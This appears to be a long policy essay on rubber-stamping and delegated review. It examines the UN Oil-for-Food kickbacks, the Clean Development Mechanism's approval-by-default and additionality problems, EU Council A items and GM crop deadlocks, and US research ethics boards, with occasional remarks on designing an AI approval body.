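Iraq turned money in the UN account into cash it controlled by having suppliers inflate their contracts. A supplier with goods worth $1 million would write a contract for $1.1 million. The UN account paid the full amount, and the supplier passed the extra $100,000 to the Iraqi government, often labeled as an after-sales service fee. In August 2000, Iraq's vice president ordered that contract prices be raised to allow for these kickbacks. The Independent Inquiry Committee concluded from ministry records and witnesses that probably all of the more than 10,000 contracts signed from about then on included a kickback.

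In 1996 the United States proposed that special examiners compare contract prices with world prices and look for fraud. Other members were surprised, but most did not oppose the idea, and the inquiry could not establish why the proposal disappeared. The final rules required the secretariat only to examine "the details of price and value".

The customs experts were not specialists in commodity prices, as their director admitted in March 2001. By 2000 they relied on internet research and on comparison with contracts that had already passed. If those earlier contracts were also overpriced, a new inflated price would look normal. The experts asked suppliers about high prices, but accepted any answer that sounded credible without checking it.

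Almost every file included the illicit payment, and the reviewers no longer had any clean files for comparison. This is nearly the opposite of the rare-target problem in the previous section.

Even so, the office did tell the 661 Committee about high prices in at least 70 contracts during 2001 and 2002. Only eleven of these warnings, including the one about the computers, went beyond a general remark that the price seemed high. The office passed on suppliers' explanations without assessing them, including one that attributed a high price partly to better negotiation with the client.

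The Independent Inquiry Committee found that members of the UN committee had placed a hold over price on one of the 70 contracts, which included CD-ROMs. The British and American missions objected to its charges for delivery and after-sales service. This hold contradicts the 2004 testimony of John Ruggie, a former adviser to Annan, who told Congress that no member had ever held any of the programme's 36,000 contracts over price. Iraqi records show that the government demanded kickbacks on at least 45 of the 70, worth about $9.2 million. Investigators could confirm that it collected the money on nine of them.

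The count is a little unfair to the members. The office had approved at least 28 of the 70 itself, under the green list or the Goods Review List, so the 661 Committee did not decide on those. The records may also miss some objections, because price was not among the standard reasons for holds in the office's database. An American official said that overpriced contracts nearly always raised some more serious concern, which the United States gave as its official reason. In at least one further case, the United States held goods as potential weapons technology and mentioned the excessive price as a second objection.

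A second test comes from the British letter of April 2001, which named fifteen contracts with payment terms that could conceal kickbacks. Fourteen of them eventually won approval, and suppliers delivered on eleven. The inquiry found evidence that Iraq had demanded kickbacks on ten of those eleven. Yet Britain had placed few holds on these contracts and kept them for only about a day, because it was worried about the Iraqis who needed the goods. Britain also did not send the letter to the whole 661 Committee because, an official explained, the letter would have become "yet another agenda item in limbo".

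The 661 Committee came very close to rubber-stamping contract prices, even when its own secretariat pointed to the problem. It clearly did not rubber-stamp contracts when it checked them for possible military use, and its critics complained that it stopped too many. An observer who looked only at the number of holds would have thought the committee strict and missed the problem with prices.

### Overload or unwillingness

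The secretariat flagged only 70 contracts, though more than 10,000 probably contained kickbacks. A shortage of time and skill explains much of this. Its contracts staff grew from seven people at the end of 1997 to 49 at the end of 2002, but the workload grew faster for most of that time, and the added staff still lacked expertise in prices. In 2003, US government auditors examined 759 contracts and found potential overpricing in at least 48% of them. The auditors had the advantage of hindsight, but specialists could evidently detect much of the overpricing.

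Overload is a poor explanation for how the members handled the warnings. The 70 contracts came to fewer than one a week over two years, and someone had already flagged the problem. The United States placed holds on 33 of them, nearly all for reasons other than price. Its officials were already reviewing these contracts, but they rarely questioned the price.

The consensus rule only partly explains why the 661 Committee did not act on kickbacks. All fifteen members had to agree before the committee could open an investigation, write to companies or change its procedures. In March 2001, the United States proposed warning suppliers that kickbacks were illegal and that companies paying them would lose future contracts. France and Russia said they were waiting for instructions from their capitals, and the committee did not adopt the proposal. After that spring, members did not discuss kickbacks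 again at a formal meeting until after the invasion. But any member could hold a contract without the others' agreement, so the rule does not explain why members did not place holds over kickbacks.

The members' handling of oil sales suggests that a determined minority could have done more. Iraq had also demanded secret surcharges from buyers of its oil, which worked as long as the official price was far enough below the market price to cover them. The 661 Committee could not agree on a response, so from the autumn of 2001 the United States and the United Kingdom withheld their approval of the oil price until after the oil had been loaded, when they could set it close to the market price. They could do this without the other members' consent. Iraq dropped the surcharges about a year later, though other members argued that the policy had cut oil exports and hurt ordinary Iraqis.

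American politicians disagreed about whom to blame. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The United Nations Oil-for-Food Program* (2005), the record of a June hearing, the Republican chairman, Ed Whitfield, accused states whose companies profited from Iraq's schemes of resisting reform. Bart Stupak, the senior Democrat, replied that the United States made exceptions for its own allies. He said that when it wanted to write to Syria about a reopened oil pipeline, other members of the UN committee pointed out that it refused to discuss the equally illegal oil trade of Jordan and Turkey. Both men were making a political case, but the Independent Inquiry Committee also describes the United States as tolerant of smuggling through Jordan and Turkey, and Russia and France as reluctant to act on Syria.

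Many officials from the member states told the inquiry that they had heard only rumours and had no proof, and several said that no company had ever complained to them. But Japan, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had all learned of specific demands for kickbacks, and the members never took the obvious step of jointly asking suppliers. Other officials said that checking prices was the secretariat's job. That was correct under the rules, but it doesn't explain why they ignored the results of those checks.

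A stronger defence is that the members had to choose, and they gave priority to keeping weapons technology out. Britain and America were already being criticised for holding up goods that Iraqis needed, and a British official considered it politically impossible to sustain a hold over price alone without the secretariat's support. If a hold over a 10% kickback had delayed medicine by months, approving the contract may well have been better for patients. But kickbacks gave the Iraqi government money outside UN control, which it could have spent on smuggled weapons more dangerous than many of the goods on hold.

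The secretariat said in its defence that it had warned the members and could do no more. Its officials believed that they had no authority to reject a contract over price, and they had conflicting duties to enforce the sanctions and to get supplies to Iraq quickly. They were also wary of accusing companies without evidence. This defence has some merit because the rules were unclear, but the office rejected thousands of applications on technicalities, and one of its officers conceded that it could have refused a contract for 100 pencils at $10,000. In February and March 2001 the office told members that it had received no formal complaints about kickbacks, although it already had written complaints. Sevan never hired the price specialists he agreed were needed, despite having the funds. The inquiry also found that he had secretly made nearly $150,000 from Iraqi oil allocations, so the members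 had delegated part of their review to an office whose head was benefiting from the government under review.

The two causes probably made each other worse. Because the price reports were thin, a member that wanted to avoid a fight could say that nothing had been proved. A British official noted that the office had only raised overpricing one contract at a time. With better staff, it might have shown the members a pattern across hundreds of contracts, which would have been harder to dismiss as rumour. But the inquiry found no sign that any member had asked the office to examine prices more closely.

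## The UN carbon-credit board and approval by default

Under the Iraq committee's no-objection procedure, one state could hold a contract for as long as it liked. A UN climate board later also used approval by default, but it made it harder to object and set a time limit on reviews.

The board ran the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries. A developer who cut emissions in a developing country, for example by building a wind farm, could earn credits worth one tonne of carbon dioxide each. Industrialised countries and their companies bought the credits and counted them towards their own limits. By October 2011 the scheme had almost 3,500 registered projects in 72 countries, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2011). (UNFCCC is the UN's climate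 convention, whose secretariat also served the board.)

Each credit lets its buyer emit an extra tonne. If the developer would have built the wind farm without the credits, nothing offsets that tonne and total emissions rise. The rules therefore required every project to be additional, meaning that emissions had to be lower than they would have been without the project.

The Executive Board, which judged this, had ten members. Five came from the UN's regional groups, two from industrialised countries, two from developing countries and one from the small island states. Governments nominated and elected them, but they served in a personal capacity and could have no financial interest in any project. They decided by consensus where possible and otherwise by a three-quarters majority. In 2007 the job took about four months a year, half of it for meetings and travel, and UNFCCC (2007) noted that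 members were not paid.

### From design document to registration

The founding rules, in UNFCCC's *Compendium of draft decisions forwarded for adoption* (2005), gave private firms most of the work of examining projects. A developer wrote a design document that predicted emissions with and without the project, then hired an auditor the Board had accredited. In a step called validation, the auditor invited public comments for 30 days, obtained the host country's written approval and judged whether the project met the rules. If the auditor was satisfied, it asked the Board to register the project.

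The secretariat checked that the file was complete and published it. From April 2007 it also wrote a summary note on each request, taking into account an outside expert's assessment.

Registration then became final after eight weeks, or four for a small project, unless a state involved in the project or at least three Board members asked for a review. After a request, the Board decided at its next meeting whether to register the project or open a full review. Two Board members supervised each review under a published UNFCCC procedure, with outside experts where needed. The Board had to finish the review by its second meeting after the request, so a request could not block a project indefinitely.

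Credits went through a similar process once the project was running. A second auditor, normally from a different firm, verified the reductions, and the credits became final after 15 days unless someone asked for a review. That review could cover only fraud, malfeasance or incompetence by the auditor.

The states involved in a project were its host and usually the buyer's home country, and both stood to gain from approval. They hardly ever asked for a review, according to *Submission to call for input* by Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group then called CDM Watch. In practice, it took three Board members to stop a request from passing.

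That threshold could easily let bad projects through if members read separately. Suppose each of the ten members has a 10% chance of spotting a particular flaw. At least one will spot it 65% of the time, but three or more will do so only 7% of the time. A secretariat note that points out the flaw to everyone makes three objections more likely, because members then tend to object at the same time. The secretariat could not trigger a review itself, but its notes probably had a large influence on which projects got one.

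### More reviews, few extra refusals

Members began to question far more requests around the time these notes appeared. The table combines figures from UNFCCC, UNFCCC (2008) and UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2009). Each reporting year ended in October, and the percentages are shares of the requests closed that year.

| Year | Submitted | Closed | Registered by default | Registered after corrections | Registered after full review | Refused |
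|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–07 | 507 | 502 | 65% | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 2007–08 | 546 | 530 | 38% | 27% | 21% | 7% |
| 2008–09 | 718 | 705 | 31% | 42% | 18% | 6% |

(In the remaining cases, the developer withdrew the request, or the Board registered the project after considering a request for review and dropping it.)

Excluding withdrawals, the number of closed requests that members had questioned rose from 170 to 468 in two years, while refusals rose only from 33 to 42. The share of questioned requests that the Board refused fell from about 19% in the first year to 9% in the third.

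Most of the extra scrutiny ended in corrections. According to IISD (2009), a think tank that reports on UN negotiations, the Board considered requests to review 55 projects at a meeting in July 2009. It registered 22 with corrections and opened full reviews of the other 33.

Members may have picked out the worst projects from the start, in which case the additional reviews would mostly have found smaller faults. The Board may also have preferred asking for better paperwork to refusing a project. A developer could then pass by rewriting a weak justification without changing the project. But the prospect of a review may have kept some bad projects from reaching the Board, a benefit the refusal figures would not show.

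In 2008–09 the Board considered an average of 73 registration cases and 20 credit requests per meeting. Five eight-hour days spent on nothing else would have allowed about 26 minutes for each. The Board complained that it had to review an "unacceptably high proportion" of projects and had too little time left for policy. One meeting in early 2010 had a record 117 registration cases, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Record of project and issuance reviews based on DOE non-compliance (Newsletter #6)* (2010).

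### A backlog before the deadline started

Approval by default should keep requests from waiting indefinitely on busy members, but the CDM still had a backlog because the time limit began only after the secretariat had checked and published the file. In both 2007 and 2008, the Board reported meeting all its registration deadlines but also reported delays in that earlier step. An approval body for AI could likewise report meeting every deadline while urgent requests waited for its secretariat to accept them.

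Developers also applied in bursts. The approved methods for calculating emissions had expiry dates, and when two of them expired in 2008, 91 requests arrived in March and 242 in August. The August requests arrived within a few days of each other and made up 36% of the year's caseload, according to the UNFCCC. That autumn the backlog stood at 209.

In 2009, the secretariat was slow to recruit staff even though funds were available (UNFCCC, 2009). It cleared the backlog in December 2010, after reassigning staff and bringing in 25 outside experts. The delay had fallen from a peak of about 90 days to less than 30, according to Eco-Business' *UN panel says has cut carbon offset backlog*.

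UNFCCC's *Average time taken from request for registration to decision to register* (2021) reports a median time from request to decision of 3.1 months over the whole life of the scheme and 2.8 months in the year to June 2021. The 2019 edition reports a median of 2.3 months for the year to September 2019. Far fewer developers were applying in those two years, so most of that time was probably spent on the procedure itself rather than in a queue.

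### Auditors chosen and paid by developers

The auditors had a conflict of interest. Each developer chose and paid the firm that would judge its project, so an auditor known for strictness could expect to lose customers. If the Board had assigned auditors and paid them out of registration fees, developers could not have shopped around for a lenient one.

Auditors did have reasons to be careful. They had to show that they had no other conflict of interest with their clients, and the Board could make spot checks and suspend them. If a review found serious deficiencies in a suspended auditor's work, and the Board had issued too many credits as a result, the auditor had to buy and cancel credits equal to the excess within 30 days. That could cost far more than the audit fee, but the auditor would have to pay only if somebody discovered the error.

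Many proposed projects reached the Board slowly or not at all. In 2007–08 developers published 1,917 design documents for comment, while auditors submitted 546 requests to the Board. Many of the rest were still under examination, so the gap overstates how strict the auditors were. Still, the Board's low refusal rate leaves out any projects the auditors had already stopped.

In 2008 the Board discussed the auditors' weak performance. UNFCCC listed options including warning letters, publishing data on each firm's performance and making auditors cover the cost of reviews. That November the Board suspended Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian company and one of the largest auditors, after a spot check. In September 2009 it suspended the British arm of SGS, another large firm.

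DNV got its accreditation back in February 2009. The Board ordered a follow-up visit within three months and a check of five randomly selected projects, according to UNFCCC. A sample of five can easily miss serious flaws. If 5% of an auditor's files had them, five random files would all be clean 77% of the time. If 20% did, all five would still be clean about a third of the time.

The Board also found it hard to do without a big auditor. In 2008 only 18 firms were accredited to validate projects, and suspending one delayed developers who had done nothing wrong. The Board adopted measures to limit that damage and made it easier for firms to qualify, which raised the number to 27 by October 2009. With more auditors, it could suspend a bad one with less disruption. However, developers also had more firms to choose from when looking for a lenient one.

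### Would the projects have happened anyway?

Additionality is hard to check because nobody can observe what a developer would have done without the credits. Developers commonly demonstrated it by showing that the project would earn too little without income from credits.

Suppose a wind farm costs $100 million and will earn $11.75 million a year for 20 years, an annual return of 10%. If investors in that country normally require 9%, the farm is worth building without credits, so it fails the test. But if the developer forecasts 8% less revenue, the return drops to about 8.8% and the project passes. An auditor can check the arithmetic and ask for evidence of wind speeds and prices, but honest forecasters could easily differ by 8%.

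The best-known early evaluation is *Is the CDM fulfilling its environmental and sustainable development objectives?* (2007), for which Lambert Schneider of the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, examined the documents of 93 randomly chosen registered projects. He estimated that additionality was unlikely or questionable for roughly 40% of registered projects, which accounted for about 20% of the expected credits. He was judging the quality of the evidence, so a project with a poor justification may still have needed the credits to go ahead.

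Nine years later, the same institute published a much harsher figure. In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016), written for the European Commission, Cames, Harthan, Füssler and colleagues assessed the CDM's rules and the economics of the main project types. They concluded that 85% of the projects they covered had a low likelihood of producing reductions that were both additional and not overestimated, and only 2% had a high likelihood.

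The study rated whole types of project, so the 85% is not the share of individual projects that were fake, though people often quote it that way. A wind farm that did depend on credits would still count among the 85% if most wind farms did not. The figure also combines projects that would have gone ahead anyway with projects that claimed too many credits.

In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (2025), Calel, Colmer, Dechezleprêtre and Glachant used data on 1,350 wind farms in India, some with credits and some without, instead of relying on the developers' documents. The economists reasoned that if developers had built a less attractive farm without credits, they would very likely have built a better one without them too. By this method, at least 52% of the approved credits went to farms that did not need them. The comparison could be wrong if the better-looking farms had costs that the data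 did not capture, such as those caused by trouble acquiring land. It is still the strongest evidence of the three, because it uses what investors actually did.

A wider review by Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), drew on studies of 2,346 projects in the CDM and other schemes and estimated that less than 16% of their credits represented real reductions. Results ranged from no statistically significant reductions for wind power in China to real reductions for 68% of credits from projects that destroyed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and factory by-product. A factory has little reason to destroy HFC-23 unless someone pays or forces it to, whereas a wind farm also earns money by selling electricity.

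These estimates measure different things, so they don't give a single error rate for the Board. But each is hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of 6–7% unless the auditors and the Board were missing many bad projects. Bad projects were probably common, as kickbacks were in Iraq's contracts, and reviewers approved them because the files contained a plausible case.

### Lists of automatically accepted projects

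Additionality was the biggest single cause of reviews and refusals, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2010). That year the Board adopted a simpler test for renewable energy projects of up to 5 megawatts. Such a project could qualify automatically if, for example, it was in one of the least developed countries or supplied households without a grid connection. A separate list for projects of up to 15 megawatts included solar power and offshore wind.

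In 2011 the Board let countries propose their own lists. A government could calculate typical emissions for a whole sector and identify technologies that would count as additional without proof from each project. These lists pre-authorized categories for one part of the test. They were narrower than a general licence because each project still needed an auditor and registration.

There is little evidence on how accurate the lists were. The larger evaluations mostly cover projects that went through the individual test, and few of them separate listed projects from the rest. A list will let through some projects that would have gone ahead anyway, but so did the individual test. If half of India's wind credits went to farms that did not need them, a list with a 20% error rate would have been cheaper and more accurate.

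A list also becomes outdated. Solar power needed subsidies almost everywhere when the Board first listed it, but the price of panels fell by more than 80% over the following decade. A solar project that was clearly additional in 2010 could be an ordinary commercial investment by 2020, so somebody has to review the list and remove entries that no longer qualify.

A list also cannot show how many credits a project should receive. A charity that gives efficient cookstoves to poor households may well depend on carbon money, which would make its project additional, and still claim several times the firewood savings that the stoves achieve.

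### The Paris Agreement's replacement

On 30 June 2023, the CDM stopped accepting requests relating to the period after 2020, according to UNFCCC's *Reference / Documentation*. Its replacement is the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, or Article 6.4 mechanism. A Supervisory Body runs it, with twelve members drawn from regional and other groups of states, much as the old Board's were.

Under the new mechanism, private auditors still examine projects, and a central body still registers them and issues credits. The rules on counting are stricter. Developers generally have to calculate reductions from a baseline below business as usual, and they must consider existing laws and policies when they argue that a project is additional.

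Old projects can transfer if they meet the new rules. The Supervisory Body approved the first transfers in February 2025, according to Carbon Pulse's *Article 6 body launches interim registry, approves first CDM transition requests* (2025). A year later, more than 165 projects approved by their host countries were transferring, according to S&P Global's *联合国根据《巴黎协定》第6.4条批准了首批碳信用，来源于缅甸清洁炉灶项目* (2026).

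The developer, the host country and people directly affected by a project now have 14 days to appeal after the Supervisory Body approves credits. CDM Watch had complained that the old system gave the public no official way to raise a concern after the comment period. The right to appeal partly addresses this, although a campaign group in another country may not count as directly affected.

The first credits, approved in February 2026, went to a project that distributes cookstoves in Myanmar. It received 58,428 credits for reductions between January 2021 and May 2022, about 40% fewer than the CDM's method would have given. The chair of the Supervisory Body said the more conservative method ensured that each credit represented a real tonne.

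In October 2026 at least 130 civil society organisations asked the Supervisory Body to suspend the project's credits, according to Down To Earth's *130 civil society groups urge UN to suspend first carbon credits* (2026). They cited analyses estimating that the project received 14 times too many credits under the CDM and still received seven times too many under the new rules. If the second estimate is right, only about 8,300 of the 58,428 credits represent real reductions. The organisations also doubted that anyone could reliably verify the stoves' effect in Myanmar's current political and security situation.

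## EU ministers who adopt decisions without discussion

Members of the carbon-credit board could let a project pass in silence without having read the file. Ministers in the Council of the European Union also approve most items without debate, but officials from every member state have normally examined those items first.

Ministers from the 27 member states adopt EU laws in the Council of the EU, usually jointly with the elected European Parliament. They meet in ten groups by subject, such as agriculture or transport. According to the Council's *Council meetings explained*, they hold 70 to 80 meetings a year, most lasting a day. That leaves them little time to read files, so officials do most of the reading.

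A proposal first goes to a working party, where experts from each government examine it. If they all agree, it needs no further discussion. If they don't, it goes to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, whose deputies handle the more technical subjects. Coreper can settle the dispute itself, send the file back to the working party or pass it to the ministers, according to EU Monitor's *The decision-making process in the Council of the European Union*.

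The ministers' agenda is divided into A items, which officials expect ministers to approve without discussion, and B items, which are for debate. Ministers adopt all the A items together at the start of the meeting. Legally there is only one Council, so the ministers for any policy area can adopt any A item. Häge notes in *Who Decides in the Council of the European Union?* (2008) that agriculture ministers can pass an asylum law if they meet next.

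### One law from proposal to adoption

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI to change the AI Act. National experts examined it first, as they do with every proposal. In early May 2026 negotiators for the Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

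The ambassadors in Coreper approved the deal on 13 May, Agence Europe reported in *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). They also authorized a letter promising that the Council would accept the text if the Parliament adopted it, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). The ministers could then hardly change the text without breaking that promise.

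The Parliament passed the law on 16 June. Six days later, the Council's secretariat sent it forward as an "I/A item" (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). This meant that neither the ambassadors nor the ministers needed to discuss it. Coreper, the ambassadors' committee, approved it on 24 June, and the ministers for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs adopted it in Luxembourg on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026).

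At the Luxembourg meeting, ministers passed an AI law that had little to do with their own departments, but their governments had done most of the work on it over the previous seven months.

### How much officials settle

For years, the standard estimate was that ministers made only 10–15% of the Council's decisions. It came from a 1997 textbook by Hayes-Renshaw and Wallace, which attributed 70% to working parties and 15–20% to Coreper. The two scholars warned that these figures were hearsay, and the original source was apparently a single member of Coreper, but other researchers and textbooks repeated them.

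*The Council Decides* (Van Schendelen, 1996) used much better evidence, the complete agendas and proceedings of all 20 meetings of agriculture ministers in 1992 and 1993, with almost 500 items. About 65% were A items. Ministers discussed the other 35% but decided only 13% of the total. The ministers' share is therefore 13% or 35%, depending on whether a discussion without a decision counts.

For the second edition of their book, published in 2006, Hayes-Renshaw and Wallace did their own count of the items on Council agendas, covering every policy area in the last three months of 2004. After Häge corrected an apparent error in their table, the share of items for debate was 34%.

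But agenda counts understate the ministers' role. After ministers agree on the substance of a law, lawyers and translators still have to finalize the text, so the law returns at a later meeting as an A item. Suppose ministers settle ten laws and officials settle another ten. The agendas will list ten B items and twenty A items, and ministers will seem to have settled a third of the laws instead of half.

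Häge avoided this problem by tracing 180 binding acts from 2003 through the Council's documents and counting each act once.

| Level | Acts on which it made the last decision | Acts for which it was the highest level to discuss them |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | 63 (35%) | 87 (48%) |
| Coreper or the agriculture committee | 40 (22%) | 38 (21%) |
| Working parties | 77 (43%) | 55 (31%) |

The last column overstates ministers' role, because it counts some discussions that were only an exchange of views. The middle column may understate it, since officials sometimes finished a file after ministers had settled the main dispute. Even by the last column's measure, just over half of the acts were never discussed by ministers.

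Häge's 35% nearly matches the 34% from the 2004 agendas, but this is partly coincidence. The agenda count included non-binding decisions, which Häge left out. It also counted some of the ministers' decisions twice, which lowered their share, and included debates that ended without a decision, which raised it.

How often ministers discuss or decide an act also depends a good deal on its subject. Andersen and Rasmussen followed 43 environmental acts from 1993 and 1994 and found that ministers discussed about three-quarters of them. In Häge's sample, ministers decided five of the six acts on employment but only seven of the 34 on economic and financial affairs.

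Across eight policy areas, ministers generally decided a smaller share of acts in busier fields, and their share was about 1.4 percentage points lower for each additional act. Overload would produce this pattern, because ministers with more files have to be more selective. But eight data points can't rule out Häge's other explanation, that governments fight harder in fields where they still dispute the EU's right to act. Those fields may also produce fewer laws, which would create the same pattern.

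The Council of the EU currently estimates that around two-thirds of agenda items are A items, close to the shares in the early 1990s and in 2004. The estimate has the same double-counting problem.

### Sound delegation or hidden decisions

Defenders of the system argue that ministers give up little control. National officials negotiate on instructions from their governments, which answer to national parliaments. Häge (2007), in *Committee decision-making in the Council*, found that officials tend to decide only the less prominent and more complex proposals, which is probably how most ministers would want to divide the work. Surveys reviewed in Häge's *Decision-making in the council of the European Union* (2008) also suggest that the officials see themselves mainly as representatives of their governments.

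Critics reply that the public can't easily tell who decided. Häge (2011) points out that officials mostly work out of public view and do not answer directly to national parliaments. A voter who dislikes a law may find that the minister who formally adopted it runs an unrelated department, and may never learn which official negotiated it. More layers of committees can make this worse. Justice and home affairs had a fourth level, and the scholar Nilsson warned that each level tended to push decisions to the next, with nobody taking responsibility.

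Some governments also have more influence in the working parties than others. Beyers and Dierickx interviewed members of 13 working parties and found that the representatives of Germany, France and the United Kingdom were at the centre of the discussions, with smaller states at the edge. Elgström and colleagues found no effect of size among Swedish officials, but Naurin later confirmed that larger states have higher standing. Some smaller states may therefore be leaving the reading to the larger ones, as most members of the Iraq committee did.

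The two sides disagree partly because defenders mostly care whether somebody examined the law on each government's behalf, while critics mostly care whether the public can hold that person responsible. A system can ensure that laws are examined well and still give the public little way to hold the examiners responsible.

A formal vote without debate is rubber-stamping only if nobody at a lower level examined the matter with the power to refuse. Officials in a working party have a limited form of that power. They can't always block a law, since a majority of governments can often outvote the rest, but they can send it up to Coreper for discussion by withholding agreement. By contrast, the UN office that checked Iraq's contracts believed it could not refuse a contract because of its price.

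The officials' power also depends on work in their capitals. If a ministry sends no instructions, its official's agreement is only one person's opinion.

All this takes time. Even if each of the 30,000 agents in the earlier estimate sent only one request a year, an AI approval body would receive 180 requests, the number of acts Häge traced over a whole year, in a little over two days.

### Reopening an A item

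Defenders also argue that any government can reopen an A item. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009), an A item comes off the agenda if a member or the Commission asks, "unless the Council decides otherwise". The Council makes such procedural decisions by simple majority, so 14 of the 27 governments can keep the item on the agenda.

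A dispute over software patents tested this safeguard under earlier rules. Ministers had informally agreed on a draft law in May 2004, and only formal adoption remained. In December, the draft was removed from the agenda of the agriculture and fisheries ministers at Poland's request, according to eWeek's *EU Council Delays Vote on Patent Proposal* (2004). The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that Poland secured two postponements in all.

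On 7 March 2005 ministers adopted the software patents text as an A item, according to EDRi's *European Council adopts software patents proposal* (2005). The Council of the EU's *Adoption of Council's Common Position on a Directive on the Patentability* (2005) records that Spain voted against and that Austria, Italy and Belgium abstained. *Council Presidency Adopts Software Patent Agreement Against Council's Rules* (2005), written by opponents of software patents, claims that Poland, Denmark and Portugal had asked for a debate and that Luxembourg, which was chairing, refused on procedural grounds. These opponents were hardly neutral, but six governments, including Poland and Denmark, added written statements to the minutes, so the agreement was probably less complete than an A item implies.

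Poland's objections therefore delayed the adoption by about eleven weeks but did not prevent it. In July the Parliament rejected the text by 648 votes to 14. According to the European Parliament's *Patent law* (2005), the member in charge of the file said that the Parliament was evenly split, and that all the political groups preferred rejection to the risk of a result they couldn't accept. The vote was therefore not a clear verdict on the Council's procedure, or even on software patents.

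### Genetically modified crops and the missing majority

On genetically modified (GM) crops, member states often fail to reach a decision at all, and the Commission decides instead.

A company that wants to sell a GM crop in the EU as food or animal feed first needs a safety assessment from the European Food Safety Authority. The Commission then drafts a decision, and a committee of national officials votes on it. If the committee supports neither approval nor rejection, the member states vote again in an appeal committee. If that vote is also inconclusive, the Commission may adopt the decision alone.

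Both approval and rejection require a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Three or fewer states can't block a majority, however large their populations. An abstention helps neither side reach the threshold.

If Germany, France, Belgium and Austria all abstain, the other 23 states cannot form a qualified majority even if they all vote the same way, because they have only about 62% of the EU's population.

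Deadlock became normal for GM food and feed. In February 2017 the Commission said that in 2015 and 2016 the law had obliged it to adopt 17 decisions on which member states had taken no position for or against. The decisions concerned GM organisms and other sensitive products, such as the weedkiller glyphosate.

A large majority of governments may not be enough to reject a GM crop. In February 2014 ministers discussed whether to let farmers grow a GM maize known as 1507. Nineteen of the 28 governments opposed it, five supported it and four intended to abstain. Under the vote weights then in force, the nineteen fell short of a qualified majority.

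The company had first applied in 2001, and in 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. After the ministers' discussion, the Commission said that it would have to approve the maize, but ten years later it still had not done so. Handing a deadlocked decision to an executive doesn't guarantee a quick result, because the executive may not want to take the blame either.

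This arrangement can suit national governments. A minister can oppose GM feed to please voters while farmers keep importing it under the Commission's approval. Some governments may abstain simply because their coalition parties can't agree on a position. In 2017 the Commission proposed ignoring abstentions in the appeal committee and publishing each state's vote, which would have made it harder for governments to avoid responsibility.

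National officials are not rubber-stamping in the GM votes, because they can read the safety assessment and many vote no. But their votes don't settle the matter. When members of the Iraq committee disagreed, the contract stayed on hold, whereas disagreement in the EU passes the decision to the Commission. If an AI approval body adopted the EU's rule, its treaty would have to specify who decides after a deadlock. If the treaty gave that role to the organisation running the AI, states that abstained could leave the decision to the organisation they were supposed to check.

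## Research ethics committees and studies that need many approvals

EU member states all vote on the same application for a GM crop, but American medical researchers have often had to submit many applications for one study, because each hospital's ethics committee had authority only over its own hospital.

These committees are called institutional review boards, or IRBs. Congress required them in 1974, two years after the press revealed that government doctors had withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in a study at Tuskegee, Alabama. A board checks, among other things, that a study keeps risks low and tells participants enough to decide whether to join. It can approve the study, demand changes or refuse. About 2,300 boards were operating in the United States in 2021, more than half of them at universities, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). (GAO, the Government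 Accountability Office, audits the US government for Congress.)

### Three levels of review

About twenty federal departments and agencies share regulations known as the Common Rule, which sorts studies by risk. The current text is in *Protection of Human Subjects* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Level | Typical study | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | An anonymous survey or a taste test | Usually nobody, once someone has confirmed that it is exempt |
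| Expedited | A small blood sample from healthy adults | The board's chair or one or more experienced members |
| Full board | A trial of a new drug | A meeting of most of the members, including a non-scientist |

Expedited review is for studies of minimal risk, meaning that participants face no more harm or discomfort than in daily life or a routine medical examination. The government publishes a list of the types of study that qualify and must reconsider it at least every eight years. Exempt types of study are pre-authorized, although a few still need a limited check, mostly on privacy.

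An expedited reviewer can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can refuse it, by a majority of the members at a meeting. Boards therefore save their meetings for risky or disputed studies, and no single member can block a researcher's work. The drawback is that a careless reviewer can approve a study that the full board would have stopped. A reviewer who thinks a listed study is too risky for expedited review also has to record why, which slightly favours the expedited route.

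### Who chooses the level

Federal guidance from 1995 says that researchers should not decide whether their own studies are exempt, and that someone who knows the regulations well should decide instead. This is presumably because researchers save time by describing their own work as harmless. An AI agent that judges whether its own actions need approval is in the same position.

If an institution wrongly treats a study as exempt, the study runs without the review it needed. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for research funded by the US health department, has repeatedly found this violation (OHRP, 2009).

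The best-known dispute of this kind concerned a checklist for reducing infections from catheters placed in large veins. Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, worked on the project with intensive care units in Michigan. Staff followed a few well-established steps, such as washing their hands, and the researchers tracked infection rates, which fell sharply. The university's board had considered the project exempt. In a July letter, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2007) found that the university had broken the regulations.

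Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan* reported that the research stopped for a time and that specialists in improving hospital care protested. In *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs*, Pronovost said that follow-up work on whether the lower infection rates had lasted also had to wait for approval from the Michigan hospitals' own boards. He argued that OHRP was encouraging hospitals to change their care without measuring the results. Pritchard, an OHRP official, replied that patients need the protections when an institution studies whether a change works.

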